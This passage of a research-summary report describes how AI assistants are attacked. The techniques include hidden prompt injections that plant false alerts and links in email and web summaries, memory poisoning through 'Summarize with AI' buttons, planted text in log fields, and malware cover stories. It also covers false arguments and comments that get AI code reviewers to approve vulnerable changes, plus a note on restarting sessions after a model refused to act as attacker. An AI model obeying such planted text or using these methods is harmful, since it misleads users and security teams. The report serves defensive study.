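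The researchers put similar text on an ordinary page of their own to check that GitHub wasn't the cause. In one version, the attacker's link appeared under a heading for additional resources. This may be a better disguise than an alert, because readers expect to find further reading at the end of a summary. Permiso didn't test it, but an attacker could presumably use the same space to reassure a person about to install a program by claiming that it had passed an independent security review.

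OpenAI's response was much less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso says it reported the problem on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies, and learned a day later that nobody could reproduce it from the details given. It sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew of a similar problem, but it doesn't show how serious the company thought the problem was. OpenAI had not confirmed a fix when Permiso published its findings, according to Lenta.ru's *Новый способ фишинга — через ChatGPT*. As with Copilot, Permiso shows successful examples without saying how many attempts they took.

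### What the reader loses on the screen

An email program shows who sent a message, many companies add a banner to mail from outside, and a browser shows the page's address. An AI assistant's summary usually replaces all this with a few paragraphs in the assistant's own layout, so the reader can't tell which sentences came from the attacker.

An attacker can also get a link into the assistant's answer. ChatGPT writes links and images in Markdown, a plain-text notation that its website turns into clickable links and pictures. Permiso mainly objects that the website treated Markdown copied from a stranger's page the same as Markdown that ChatGPT had composed. The attacker's link appeared as a normal part of the answer, with no label showing its source.

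Images also gave him information about the reader, because the website fetched them from his server as soon as the answer appeared. From each request he learned her network address, her type of browser and the exact time. If he had sent the page's address to only one person, he would know that she had just read a summary of it and that this was a good time to telephone her.

An image can also be a QR code. On a computer, a person can hover over a link to see where it leads, her browser may block a known phishing page, and her password manager won't recognise a false domain. Scanning a code with her phone bypasses these checks. Permiso claims that it bypasses every desktop defence against bad links, which may be true, but phones have defences too. Most camera apps show at least part of the address before opening it, and phone browsers also have blocklists. She is most likely to lose her employer's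 protection, especially if the phone is her own.

Permiso calls the overall effect *trust transfer*, meaning that people extend their trust in the assistant to text that came from an email or a web page. The company argues that years of training have taught people to be suspicious of emails but not of summary panels. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who did the Copilot research, was struck less by Copilot following the attacker's instructions than by how much more convincing the text looked inside the assistant. This is plausible, but Ahmeti knew that the alert was fake. Permiso did not show its summaries to test participants, and only an experiment could show how many people would click.

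### An email written for two readers

The Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT cases are all demonstrations by researchers, but on 7 October 2026 Barracuda described a campaign in which criminals had apparently used a similar attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the emails combined an ordinary trick aimed at the recipient with hidden instructions for their AI assistant.

The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, with the password given in the text. The recipient could open the file, but mail scanners often can't, so the AI was unlikely to detect what it contained. The email also included hidden text meant for the AI, which the recipient was unlikely to notice.

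The two parts support each other. A recipient who doesn't use an assistant may still open the attachment. If a recipient who does use one overlooks the email, the assistant may describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary and send her back to it. Adding the hidden text takes the attacker almost no effort and doesn't weaken the original trick, as long as no filter detects the text.

Barracuda didn't disclose how many of these emails it had found, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report that any assistant obeyed the instructions, only that one could. The campaign is therefore evidence that attackers are trying to shape summaries, but not of how often they succeed.

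In another of Barracuda's examples, which closely resembles the accounts clerk's case, an invoice email contained hidden instructions telling the assistant to add a false priority action, changing a supplier's payment details. If that worked, the clerk would find the change on her to-do list for today rather than in a message from a supplier claiming to have changed banks. The usual advice is to verify unexpected requests, but an item on her own task list doesn't look like one. Infosecurity Magazine includes this among Barracuda's real-world examples but gives no date, number of emails or outcome.

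### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

A false alert affects only one answer, but Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes attempts to influence answers the assistant will give weeks later.

Many assistants keep a *memory*, a set of notes about the user that carries over between conversations, which may include that she prefers short answers or works in accounts. Some companies exploit this with a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may later treat the note as the user's own preference.

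This text can be visible to the user. Anyone who hovers over the button can see it in the link, and it then appears in the box where the user types. Being in that box may also help it get past defences. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among its safeguards, but here the outside content looks like an instruction from the user.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, in more than a dozen industries. Tools for building the buttons are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI.

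In one request, a security vendor asked the assistant to remember the vendor as an authority for research on certain security topics. Suppose an IT manager clicks that button and his assistant saves the note. Two months later, he asks how serious a newly reported flaw is, or which product would protect his firm against it. The assistant may favour the vendor's publications, and the vendor earns more if he thinks the flaw is serious. The material he is asking about need not be malicious, so searching it for hidden text would not reveal the saved note.

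A criminal could use the method more directly, by getting an assistant to remember a lookalike of a supplier's domain as trustworthy and sending the false bank details a few weeks later. Microsoft reports no such case, although one of the requests it found promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known website. It also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments that strangers leave there. A fraudster could then take advantage of an honest company's self-promotion by posting comments on its site.

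Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses everything in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. But a planted preference leaves evidence. In Copilot and most other assistants with a memory, a user who thinks to check can open the list of saved notes and delete any she doesn't recognise.

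### Are there known victims?

Figueroa, Permiso and Microsoft don't identify anyone who lost money or a password through a manipulated summary or memory, and neither does Infosecurity Magazine's account of Barracuda's research. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a May blog post, reports only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims so far. That figure covers every kind of prompt injection, so the number deceived by a false alert in a summary could well be zero.

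Most of these sources are companies that profit from concern about the problem. Permiso sells security for AI agents, Darktrace sells email protection, and Microsoft sells both an assistant and tools to defend it. In *Threat Spotlight* (2025), Barracuda advertises an email protection suite that it says adapts to prompt injection. Their predictions should be read with care, but Darktrace's low figure is more credible because a company selling protection has little to gain from understating the danger. Google did have a reason to understate it when it said it had seen no attacks, because the flaw was in its own product.

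Phishers still have more reason to hide harmless filler than false alerts. The million or more filler emails that Barracuda counted were retail scams about things like gift cards and expiring loyalty points, according to LineaEDP's *Phishing*. Filler can help a scam email reach the inbox whatever software the recipient uses. A false alert works only if the recipient asks for a summary and the assistant follows the planted text. False alerts therefore bring a much smaller return to a phisher who sends millions of emails, though that return will grow as more mail programs summarise messages automatically.

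The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who called the number in a false Gemini alert would remember a warning from Google and a phone call, and would have no reason to mention the newsletter they had been summarising. Unless an investigator examined the email's code, the police would record an ordinary phone scam.

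## How are the AI assistants of security analysts and code reviewers misled?

Security analysts and code reviewers use AI assistants because they have too much to read. One night can produce a million log lines, a malware sample can contain thousands of functions, and a popular software project gets code from strangers every day. Attackers can plant claims in all of this, often without using white text or tiny fonts. Security professionals expect attackers to have written some of what they examine, which should make them harder to fool than an accounts clerk. But an analyst who asks for a summary of a million log lines is unlikely to see the one line an attacker wrote for her assistant.

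### Log fields that an outsider fills in

The analyst works in a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's logs and alerts for intrusions. The systems that write these logs copy down much of what outsiders send, yet the entries look trustworthy because the systems belong to the organisation. A web server records the address a visitor requests and the *user agent*, a line of text identifying his browser, which he can replace with any sentence he likes. If he tries to log in, the system may record the username he typed, even if no such user exists. He also chooses the domain names he looks up and the contents of the forms he submits.

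Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that delivering the misleading text takes the attacker no extra work. Servers log attempted break-ins by design, so one request can contain both the attack and a sentence excusing it. The attacker needs no password or access to the internal network, and only has to guess that an AI will read the log.

They tested this on artificial log entries, 200 for each condition. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to smuggle database commands through a web form. The researchers added planted text to one outsider-controlled field in each malicious entry, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then processed the entries one at a time. It had to label the event, summarise it or recommend a response. The table gives the failure rates with a prompt that contained no defence:

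| Planted text | Label: attack called benign | Summary: attack omitted, softened or excused | Recommendation: no action or no escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority, such as a note from a SOC administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure, imitating the end of the log and a finished verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

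Direct commands corrupted one summary in 14 and one recommendation in 11. Pandey and Bhujang call these commands ineffective, but that is true only of the labels, so a team that tested only labels would wrongly conclude that its assistant was immune.

False claims of authority got 82 of the 120 attacks labelled benign. Similar notices mostly backfired in the email tests by Hasan and his colleagues. A note from an administrator may seem more normal in a security log than in an email, but this explanation is only a guess because the two studies used different models.

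The results cover only the malicious entries and give no false positive rate for the 80 harmless ones.

### How a summary can hide an attack

A model that summarises an event chooses what to mention, so it can mislead an analyst without giving a label they could question. With forged structure, 96% of the summaries failed, but Pandey and Bhujang counted none with an explicit "benign" label. The model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. Monitoring software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

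The count of zero is doubtful because the paper's own example of a successful attack with forged structure is a summary that calls the entry routine traffic and says it "has been classified as benign". Dividing the failures differently between false verdicts and omissions wouldn't change the 96% total, but it could change the claim that almost all were omissions.

The study didn't measure how often GPT-4o-mini overlooks attacks when it summarises malicious entries without planted text. The disguised commands are a fairly good substitute for that comparison. They had no effect on any task, which means the model reported the attack in all 120 summaries where they were used, so poor summarising can't explain the 96%.

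Each summary covered a single log entry. An analyst investigating a break-in would more likely ask about hundreds of entries at once, and nobody knows how well the attack would work then. The summary might still mention the intruder because of other traces in the log, but an omission is harder to notice when everything else in the summary is correct.

The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and evidence suggests it is unusually easy to sway. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models found known vulnerabilities in 247 files of real code. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the files when given a neutral prompt, but only 3.6% when the prompt asserted that the code was free of that type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8% between the same prompts. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini also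 flagged about 97% of files whose vulnerability the developers had already fixed, so it may well have been too ready to call log entries malicious.

Pandey and Bhujang's rates therefore show that attackers can manipulate an AI's advice through log fields, but the rates are a poor estimate of how often this would work on a current model. Pandey and Bhujang also tried three ways of hardening the prompt or the output, and none stopped the attacks completely.

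### Malware with a cover story

An analyst can use software and an LLM to examine a suspicious file without running it. The software extracts the file's readable text, the operating-system functions it uses, and details such as its product name and date. The LLM uses these to give a verdict with reasons. The malware's author can add text that the program never uses, and the software will pass it to the LLM with everything else.

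In 2025, the security company Check Point documented an early attempt to mislead AI analysers, a malware sample named Skynet that contained a blunt instruction to them. The attempt failed, and *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI recognised the instruction and refused to follow it.

Choi and his colleagues instead added text to malware that presented the file as part of a real company's security software and explained its suspicious behaviour as routine monitoring. They also changed details such as the version number and date to match. They left the program's instructions unchanged, and the added text contained no commands to the model.

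Gemini 2.5 Pro initially called 35 of 50 Windows malware samples malicious. With a cover story, it called 30 of those 35 benign, but when blunt commands were planted in the same files, it called none of them benign.

The cover story worked because it explained the evidence. Both spyware and software that protects an office PC may capture the screen, read the clipboard and set itself to start with the computer. Of three simpler stories tested on Gemini, calling the file an academic sample got 40% of the malware past it, calling it part of an authorised security test got 51% past, and calling it a security product checking itself got 83% past. The last story worked best because it gave each suspicious function a reason to be there. The training-exercise claim on phishing pages works in much the same way, because it explains the mismatched address.

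The story worked less well on 40 Linux samples, of which Gemini called 16 benign. Many of the samples resembled programs for hijacking household devices, which have less in common with security software.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never called a Windows sample benign. Claude sometimes treated the story as evidence of malware, on the grounds that legitimate products rarely contain text meant to convince an analyst they are safe. But GPT gave 25 of the 35 files a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. A security operations center that reviews files with the worst verdicts first would reach these files later.

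Those two counts probably overstate the effect. The 35 files were those that Gemini had called malicious, and GPT and Claude may have been less certain about some of them before the attack. The paper's comparison of confidence scores includes nine samples that GPT rated "suspicious" both before and after the attack. If these are among the 25, the cover story didn't change GPT's verdict on them.

Even when GPT still correctly called a file malicious, the attack lowered its stated confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was statistically significant, but Choi and colleagues had no analysts read the output, so it is hard to say whether an analyst would act differently if confidence fell from, say, 0.95 to 0.88.

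The researchers changed each file once and didn't revise the story after seeing the model's verdict. A malware author with access to the same model could keep rewriting the story until the file passed. Adding a warning to Gemini's prompt that text inside a file is only a claim reduced the benign verdicts from 29 to 15 of 35, so a malware author would still have a good chance of passing on the first try.

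### Assistants that take programs apart

After the first verdict, an analyst may want to know what a program does. Working this out from the finished program is called *reverse engineering*. Tools such as Ghidra turn the program's machine code back into something like readable source code, and an AI assistant can now run Ghidra and explain the result.

Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, planted text in a program that only prints "Hello, World!". The text imitated a record of the assistant's earlier work, in which it had noticed a mistake in Ghidra's output and run the tool again. The record included false results for a different program. The assistant then reported that the program printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers. In a second example, it described a program that creates a file as one that adds two numbers.

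An automated search found wording that misled Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the same files then misled the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model's report listed "Hello, World!" among the text the program prints, but its conclusion did not take this into account. An analyst who read the whole report could have noticed the contradiction.

These were tiny, purpose-built programs. Ghidra also shortens very long pieces of text, which limits the complexity of the false account an attacker can plant in one place.

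In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on harmless test programs. In one, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each examined 20 programs, with and without planted text suggesting an unsafe action. They proposed the action in 35 of the 40 cases with the text and in none without it. In another, the models worked with output from real analysis tools. The planted text reached them in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the action.

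A broader comparison of four models was inconclusive. With an unprotected interface, planted content raised the rate of the attacker's intended errors by 3.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 9.6, so the true effect could be zero. The effect evidently depends heavily on how the software presents the text to the model, so the 35 out of 40 result shouldn't be taken as typical of these assistants.

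Santos-Grueiro found that several analysis tools can appear to corroborate a false claim when they are all picking up the same planted text. Suppose a malware author plants the name of a capability that his program doesn't have. Three tools each find the name, and the assistant's report cites three pieces of evidence for the capability, though all three come from the same few words. When the models wrote reports from the combined output of three tools, a checking rule that counted each tool separately accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. With only one tool's output, it accepted none. A rule that traced the evidence to its origin rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

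Analysts are trained to look for corroboration, and a report that cites three tools appears to provide it. The malware's author could use this to misdirect an investigation even though the model had correctly called the file malicious.

Malware authors have kept experimenting since Skynet. Santos-Grueiro cites a SentinelLABS report on macOS.Gaslight, which contains a series of fake system messages meant to steer an AI away from analysing it. He also cites a report by the security company Socket on the Hades attacks, which used similar decoy text. The reports show that attackers are trying to mislead AI assistants, but Santos-Grueiro gives no evidence that the text fooled any of them.

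### Arguing for a dangerous change

A contributor proposes a change to a project's code by submitting a *pull request*, which shows the lines to add and remove along with the contributor's description of the change. An AI reviewer may comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, usually decides whether to merge the change. According to an industry report cited by Alexopoulos and colleagues, one in seven pull requests involved AI review by late 2025.

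An attacker controls the code, its comments, the description of the change and his replies to the reviewer. In their main experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to undo 33 earlier security fixes in private copies of 20 real projects, which would bring back publicly known flaws. Some of the projects use Anthropic's Claude Code as a reviewer, and the others use CodeRabbit, a specialised review service.

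When the description only named the changed files, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 requests. The researchers then added stock claims, for example that an expert had written the code or that the change improved security. In 264 tests, these claims improved the attacker's result once, and that success disappeared when the researchers repeated the review. Some claims made the result worse for the attacker. Claude Code wrote about one request that security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments.

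Arguments tailored to each change were far more effective. An AI wrote one for each of the 33 flawed changes, and the reviewers approved 15. For the rest, the AI read the reviewer's objections and rewrote the text up to ten times, which brought the total approved to 32. Four of those had also passed with the bare description, so the arguments changed the outcome for 28 of the other 29. When the researchers removed the descriptions, commit messages and comments, the reviewers again caught every flaw they had caught at the start, which confirms that the text had misled them.

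One change to Strapi, a popular system for managing website content, removed a check on what users could access. Its description included a formal-looking proof that the change couldn't give anyone extra access. Claude Code scored the change's security 10 out of 10 and praised the analysis, so a maintainer who read the review would see her own tool endorsing the attacker's argument.

Many projects publish the instructions they give their AI reviewer, so an attacker can test the attack on a private copy for less than $2 per attempt and submit only the version that passes. The real reviewer may still react differently. When the researchers repeated each successful review five times, Claude Code approved again in 76% of the reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%.

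The only change that never passed used a notoriously dangerous function, which CodeRabbit flagged every time, whatever justification was offered. A simple rule can therefore sometimes protect against persuasion better than a careful reading does.

### False comments beside the flaw

Code comments, unlike a pull request's description, remain in the files after the merge. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's *ALIBI* (2026), unrelated to the malware study of the same name, tests whether a false comment can hide a flaw from an AI vulnerability detector.

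The flaw was a missing check for an empty memory address, which can crash a program. An AI wrote 125 new functions containing it, and four research detectors each caught between 105 and 115 of them. The attacking AI then added comments claiming, for instance, that another part of the program had already ruled out the dangerous case. The detectors couldn't confirm this from the code they had, and they accepted it anyway:

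| Detector | Underlying model | Flaws caught at first | Then missed because of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 113 | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 111 | 95.5% |
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 115 | 97.4% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 105 | 100% |

VulTrial did worst even though it makes several AI agents debate each suspected flaw. One agent defends the code, and it could use the comment as an argument. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's example, another agent objected that the comment's claim might not always hold, but the review board dismissed the objection as speculative.

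The success rates are high partly because the attacker had up to 60 attempts per flaw and needed only one to succeed. He could try ten kinds of comment and rewrite each up to five times after reading the detector's reasoning.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared the kinds of comment separately and found that an invented step-by-step security analysis was the most effective, at 81%, followed by fake reports from well-known analysis tools at 70–74% and a plain note at 69%. Fake test results reached only 46%. One detector reasoned, as a good human reviewer would, that passing tests might not cover every real situation.

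All four detectors used small or fairly old models, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments would work as well against the reviewers that software projects use now.

### Newer reviewers and attackers who change the code

In October, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI reviewers to approve vulnerable code, in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. They used 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working demonstration, from 132 code repositories. The reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and an automated check confirmed that an attacker could still exploit the vulnerability.

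The researchers gave each method up to five attempts per vulnerability. They included their own versions of the tailored descriptions from Alexopoulos and colleagues and the false comments from Wu and Nita-Rotaru. The table shows how many of the 159 attacks succeeded:

| What the attacker changes | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The description, revised after each rejection | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
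| The description, using five prepared versions | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| A comment, revised after each rejection | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| The code itself, revised after each rejection | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |

In the earlier study, tailored descriptions succeeded in 32 of 33 cases and comments in more than 90%. The smaller number of attempts doesn't explain the drop for descriptions, because all 17 of the earlier successes against Claude Code came within four revisions. Newer models are one likely cause. Another is that these reviewers could run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had blocked Claude Code from doing. A reviewer that can try an attack relies less on a written argument that the attack is impossible.

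Gong and colleagues were also testing rival methods against their own, and small differences in how they rebuilt the rival methods could have made those methods less effective. Even so, the low success rates they found for those methods are the better guide to current reviewers. The earlier successes show what persuasive text could do to older models, or to a reviewer that couldn't check the text by experiment.

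In the researchers' own attack, the attacker follows the reviewer's advice and fixes the problem it found, but leaves another way to exploit the flaw. In one case, a file-serving program let visitors reach folders they shouldn't see. The reviewer described the faulty check, the attacker repaired it, and the reviewer tested the repair and approved the change. But the program still followed links from the permitted folder to files elsewhere, so visitors could read private files.

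The attack succeeded more often when the attacker received more detailed feedback. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 19 of 159 cases when the attacker learned only that the reviewer had rejected the change, in 25 when the attacker also learned where the problem was, and in 33 with the full explanation. Withholding that explanation would also hurt honest contributors, who need it to fix their mistakes.

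The attacker did best when he could revise the code and the description and also reply to the reviewer, which raised his successes against Sonnet 5 to 70, or 44%. A partial repair lets the attacker include something true in the accompanying explanation. In one case with a partial repair, the reviewer accepted without checking a claim that the repair also covered a second route through the code.

About 6% of the changes passed Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, before the attacker had any feedback, so some of the successes were ordinary mistakes by the reviewer.

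GPT-5.5 usually refused to play the attacker, so the researchers used Sonnet 5, explained their purpose, and started a new session whenever it refused. A criminal might have more trouble getting a model to cooperate, or might use one with fewer safeguards.

### What the analyst or maintainer would have done

None of these seven works measured decisions by people who had read the AI's output, so none gives a failure rate for the human and AI together. Crawford and colleagues say that a human analyst would easily recognise their long planted text as suspicious, but they didn't test this, and the claim assumes that the analyst opens the reconstructed code. The assistant's report didn't mention the planted text, so an analyst who used the report to decide which programs to examine more closely might never open that code.

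Gong and colleagues come closest to testing human judgment. To check their automated results, they had a researcher rate the 33 approved attacks and the 33 genuine repairs without knowing which were which. He was uncertain about two, and 61 of his other 64 ratings agreed with the automated results. So someone looking carefully for a surviving flaw could usually tell whether there was one. But he had been asked to rate security, unlike a busy maintainer with an AI's approval in front of them.

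A maintainer may also find these attacks more persuasive than the AI did. The description is addressed to her as well, and she may not have time to check a page of technical argument. With code revision, the pull request looks like an honest one, because she sees a contributor who received a specific criticism, fixed the problem promptly and won the reviewer's approval.

A code reviewer at least has the changed code on her screen when she decides. If an analyst's AI summary leaves out a break-in, she has to go back to the logs to find it, and the summary gives her no reason to look.

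## When a detector misses a phishing page, do people notice?

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to persuade someone to type in a password. Researchers need to know how well people judge such pages without advice before they can measure what AI advice adds to people's judgment, or what an attacker gains by corrupting that advice. The evidence comes from a few experiments in which people looked at screenshots of login pages and other web pages.

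### Fooling the detector without alarming the visitor

An attacker who alters a phishing page to evade a detector must still make it look right to the victim. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* describes getting past the detector as necessary but not sufficient.

The two requirements conflict most directly when the detector judges pages by their appearance. It flags pages that closely resemble a known brand's site but have a different address. An exact copy of the Netflix login page would be the most convincing to a customer and the easiest for this detector to catch. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) points out that attackers rely mainly on visual deception to seem credible, but to evade this detector, the phisher has to make the page look less like Netflix.

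An earlier project collected 100 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector in July 2022, and two researchers tried to work out how. They found the company name in an altered style on 25 pages, a blurry logo on 23, cropping on 20 and no logo on 13. They couldn't ask the phishers what they intended, so some of the blurry logos may be careless copies.

### Pages that had passed a commercial detector

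For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues got hundreds of phishing screenshots from a security company they call Sigma. Sigma's detector scores how closely each page matches the sites of known brands and blocks it if the score is high enough. The screenshots came from pages with middling scores, which the detector had let through and Sigma's analysts had later confirmed as phishing. Sigma also runs other defences, which may have caught some of them.

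The researchers advertised a survey on "website content perception" on social media and didn't mention phishing. Most of the 126 respondents lived in Austria, Germany or Switzerland. They saw 20 screenshots, 18 of them phishing pages, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each showed a webpage of a popular brand. The researchers took a 4 or 5 to mean that the person believed the page was genuine.

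The phishing pages' average rating was about 4, but ratings varied widely between pages. An Instagram login page that differed from the real one only in the style of its footer averaged about 4.8. A Netflix page with a distorted logo averaged about 4.5, and another with a completely different design averaged about 3. Among the 103 German-speaking participants, 8% gave the Instagram page a 3 or lower, compared with 16% for the first Netflix page and 59% for the second. About two in five therefore accepted the second Netflix page, which the researchers had classed as very easy to spot.

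These ratings probably overstate how many people would have typed in a password. A participant could agree that a screenshot showed a Netflix page without considering whether the page was safe. The team also chose the 18 pages to cover a range of difficulty. Most of the pages Sigma supplied were poorly made, so a random sample would probably have fooled fewer people.

The most convincing pages came first, because an obvious fake at the start would have made people suspicious of the rest. Participants gave lower ratings as the survey went on, but because the order was fixed, the effect of growing suspicion can't be separated from that of pages that were easier to spot. The survey also included no phishing pages that the detector had caught, so it can't show whether the pages the detector missed were better or worse at fooling people than those it caught.

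### Altered and unaltered pages compared

The 2024 paper made that comparison in two online studies, each with 235 American participants. Everyone saw 15 screenshots, seven of genuine pages and eight of phishing pages, covering 15 well-known brands such as PayPal and DHL. In the first study, the phishing pages were unaltered. In the second, four were pages the researchers had altered and four came from the collection of 100 real pages. The researchers told participants that the task was to spot phishing.

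To make the altered pages, they first built a detector that examines a page's HTML. It caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and used only the results that got past it. The table shows how often people recognised each kind of page as phishing:

| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
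| Small images added at the foot of the page | 53% |
| Password visible in its box | 56% |
| Real pages that had passed a commercial detector | 63% |
| Typing errors added to the text | 85% |

Participants also called 14% of the genuine pages phishing in the first study and 12% in the second.

*PhishLang* (2024), which presents a phishing detector, argues that alterations often leave visible traces that make people suspicious. The typing errors clearly did, but replacing the whole background, a much larger visual change, made no measurable difference. Neither did the added images or the visible password, although the margin of error is wide enough to hide a real difference of several percentage points.

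The real pages were significantly easier to recognise than the unaltered ones, but the alterations may not be the reason. The real pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands, and the unaltered pages came from a different collection, published in 2018. Everyone who saw the real pages also saw a page with added typing errors, which may have made them warier of the others.

Even a clumsy alteration can help an attacker fool more people. If he puts up 100 unaltered pages and the detector catches 98, two reach a visitor, and one of those is likely to fool her. If he adds typing errors and all 100 pages get through, 15 will fool their visitors. If he changes the background instead, 50 will. These figures assume that the alteration always gets past the detector, which the study can't confirm because it kept only the pages that got through. But the alteration would have to fail very often before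 the attacker was better off without it.

The altered web pages were no harder for people to judge than the unaltered ones, and some were easier, so people and this detector seem to make different mistakes. One likely reason is that the detector relied on properties of the HTML that people don't see. A language model reads much of the same text as a visitor to the page, so the accounts clerk and her assistant may make more similar mistakes.

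### The signs people mention

Participants in the 2024 studies also wrote down what had influenced them. The researchers analysed the comments from the second study that mentioned a part of the page or a feeling about it. When people thought a page was phishing, 38% of these comments were about the text, most often typing errors. The layout and what the page asked them to do came up in 23% each, and images in 9%. One participant doubted a DHL page because DHL doesn't normally require a login to track a parcel.

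People who thought a page was genuine gave vaguer reasons. Almost half of their comments named no particular feature of the page and said, for example, that it looked like the PayPal login page. Some reasons, such as that Google is a reputable search engine, were not evidence that the page was genuine.

People often rejected an altered page without mentioning the alteration. Of 89 comments on pages with a new background, only three mentioned it, while 43 gave other reasons for correctly calling the page phishing. Of 137 comments on pages with a visible password, 11 mentioned it. People mentioned typing errors more often, in 69 of 93 comments, although one participant wrote that everything looked normal on a page with such errors.

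This helps explain why three of the alterations barely changed the detection rate. People who caught these pages mostly reacted to faults that were there before the alteration, such as an odd request or an unfamiliar layout. An attacker who also fixed those faults would probably fool more people.

An attacker can most easily fool both the model and the person by changing the text. Hasan and his colleagues found that rewriting phishing emails with a chatbot got some of them past the models they tested. The same rewriting would also remove the mistakes that people notice most, so having to fool both hardly limits the attacker here.

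### Expertise and familiarity

In the 2024 studies, people who said they knew about phishing were 3.6 percentage points more accurate, a difference of about half a page out of the 15 each person judged. Computer knowledge, age, gender, education and time spent on the survey made no statistically significant difference. Security knowledge had no measurable effect either, but only 30 of the 470 participants claimed to have any, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

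Draganovic and colleagues found that expertise had a larger effect, though not on the most convincing fakes. Participants who were heavily involved with IT gave the 18 phishing pages an average rating of 3.98, compared with 4.27 for those who used IT only for entertainment or when necessary. On the first four pages, which were among the hardest, the averages were 4.46 and 4.56, and the difference was not significant. The experts became more sceptical only later, when the pages had more obvious faults. The researchers' tests treat all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 18, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

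Both teams report that people did worse with brands they knew. In the 2024 studies, participants with about an even chance of being right were roughly four percentage points less accurate on brands whose sites they visited sometimes or frequently. That estimate combines phishing and genuine pages, so it doesn't isolate the effect on phishing. The researchers suspect overconfidence. One Wells Fargo customer, who had checked their account just before the survey, confidently declared a fake Wells Fargo page genuine.

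In the 2023 survey, participants familiar with a brand rated its phishing pages 4.14 on average, and the others rated them 3.96. This small gap may simply exist because people who have never heard of a brand have good reason to hesitate before agreeing that a screenshot shows a popular one, even if they suspect nothing.

### Blurred and rotated logos

In *From ML to LLM*, Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built PhishOracle, a tool that randomly adds features of phishing pages to genuine pages. Some of these features are in the code, while others are visible, such as a faded, rotated or blurred logo. Phishpedia, which recognises logos, caught about 82% of ordinary phishing pages but only 40% of PhishOracle's. A detector using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 97% to 80% when given screenshots.

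The team also asked 52 students and IT professionals aged 19 to 26 to label screenshots as phishing or legitimate. Each person saw ten genuine pages and 15 to 20 phishing pages with visible alterations. On average, participants labeled about 48% of the phishing pages legitimate.

A result so close to half is hard to interpret, because people would score about the same by guessing. The phishing pages were copies of genuine ones, and the researchers had covered the address bar, so the altered logo was often the only evidence a participant had. The 48% measures how often people missed or excused such a change. The study didn't include unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so it can't show whether the change made a typical phishing page more or less convincing. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't say that they chose pages a detector had missed, so the study doesn't establish that the same pages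 fooled both the detectors and the participants.

### Text that only the model reads

If the attacker hides text in a phishing page's code, the page looks the same to visitors. Their chance of recognising it should therefore match that for an unaltered phishing page, which was about one in two in the 2024 baseline. The attacker can fool the model without making more visitors suspicious, which removes the second half of the double constraint.

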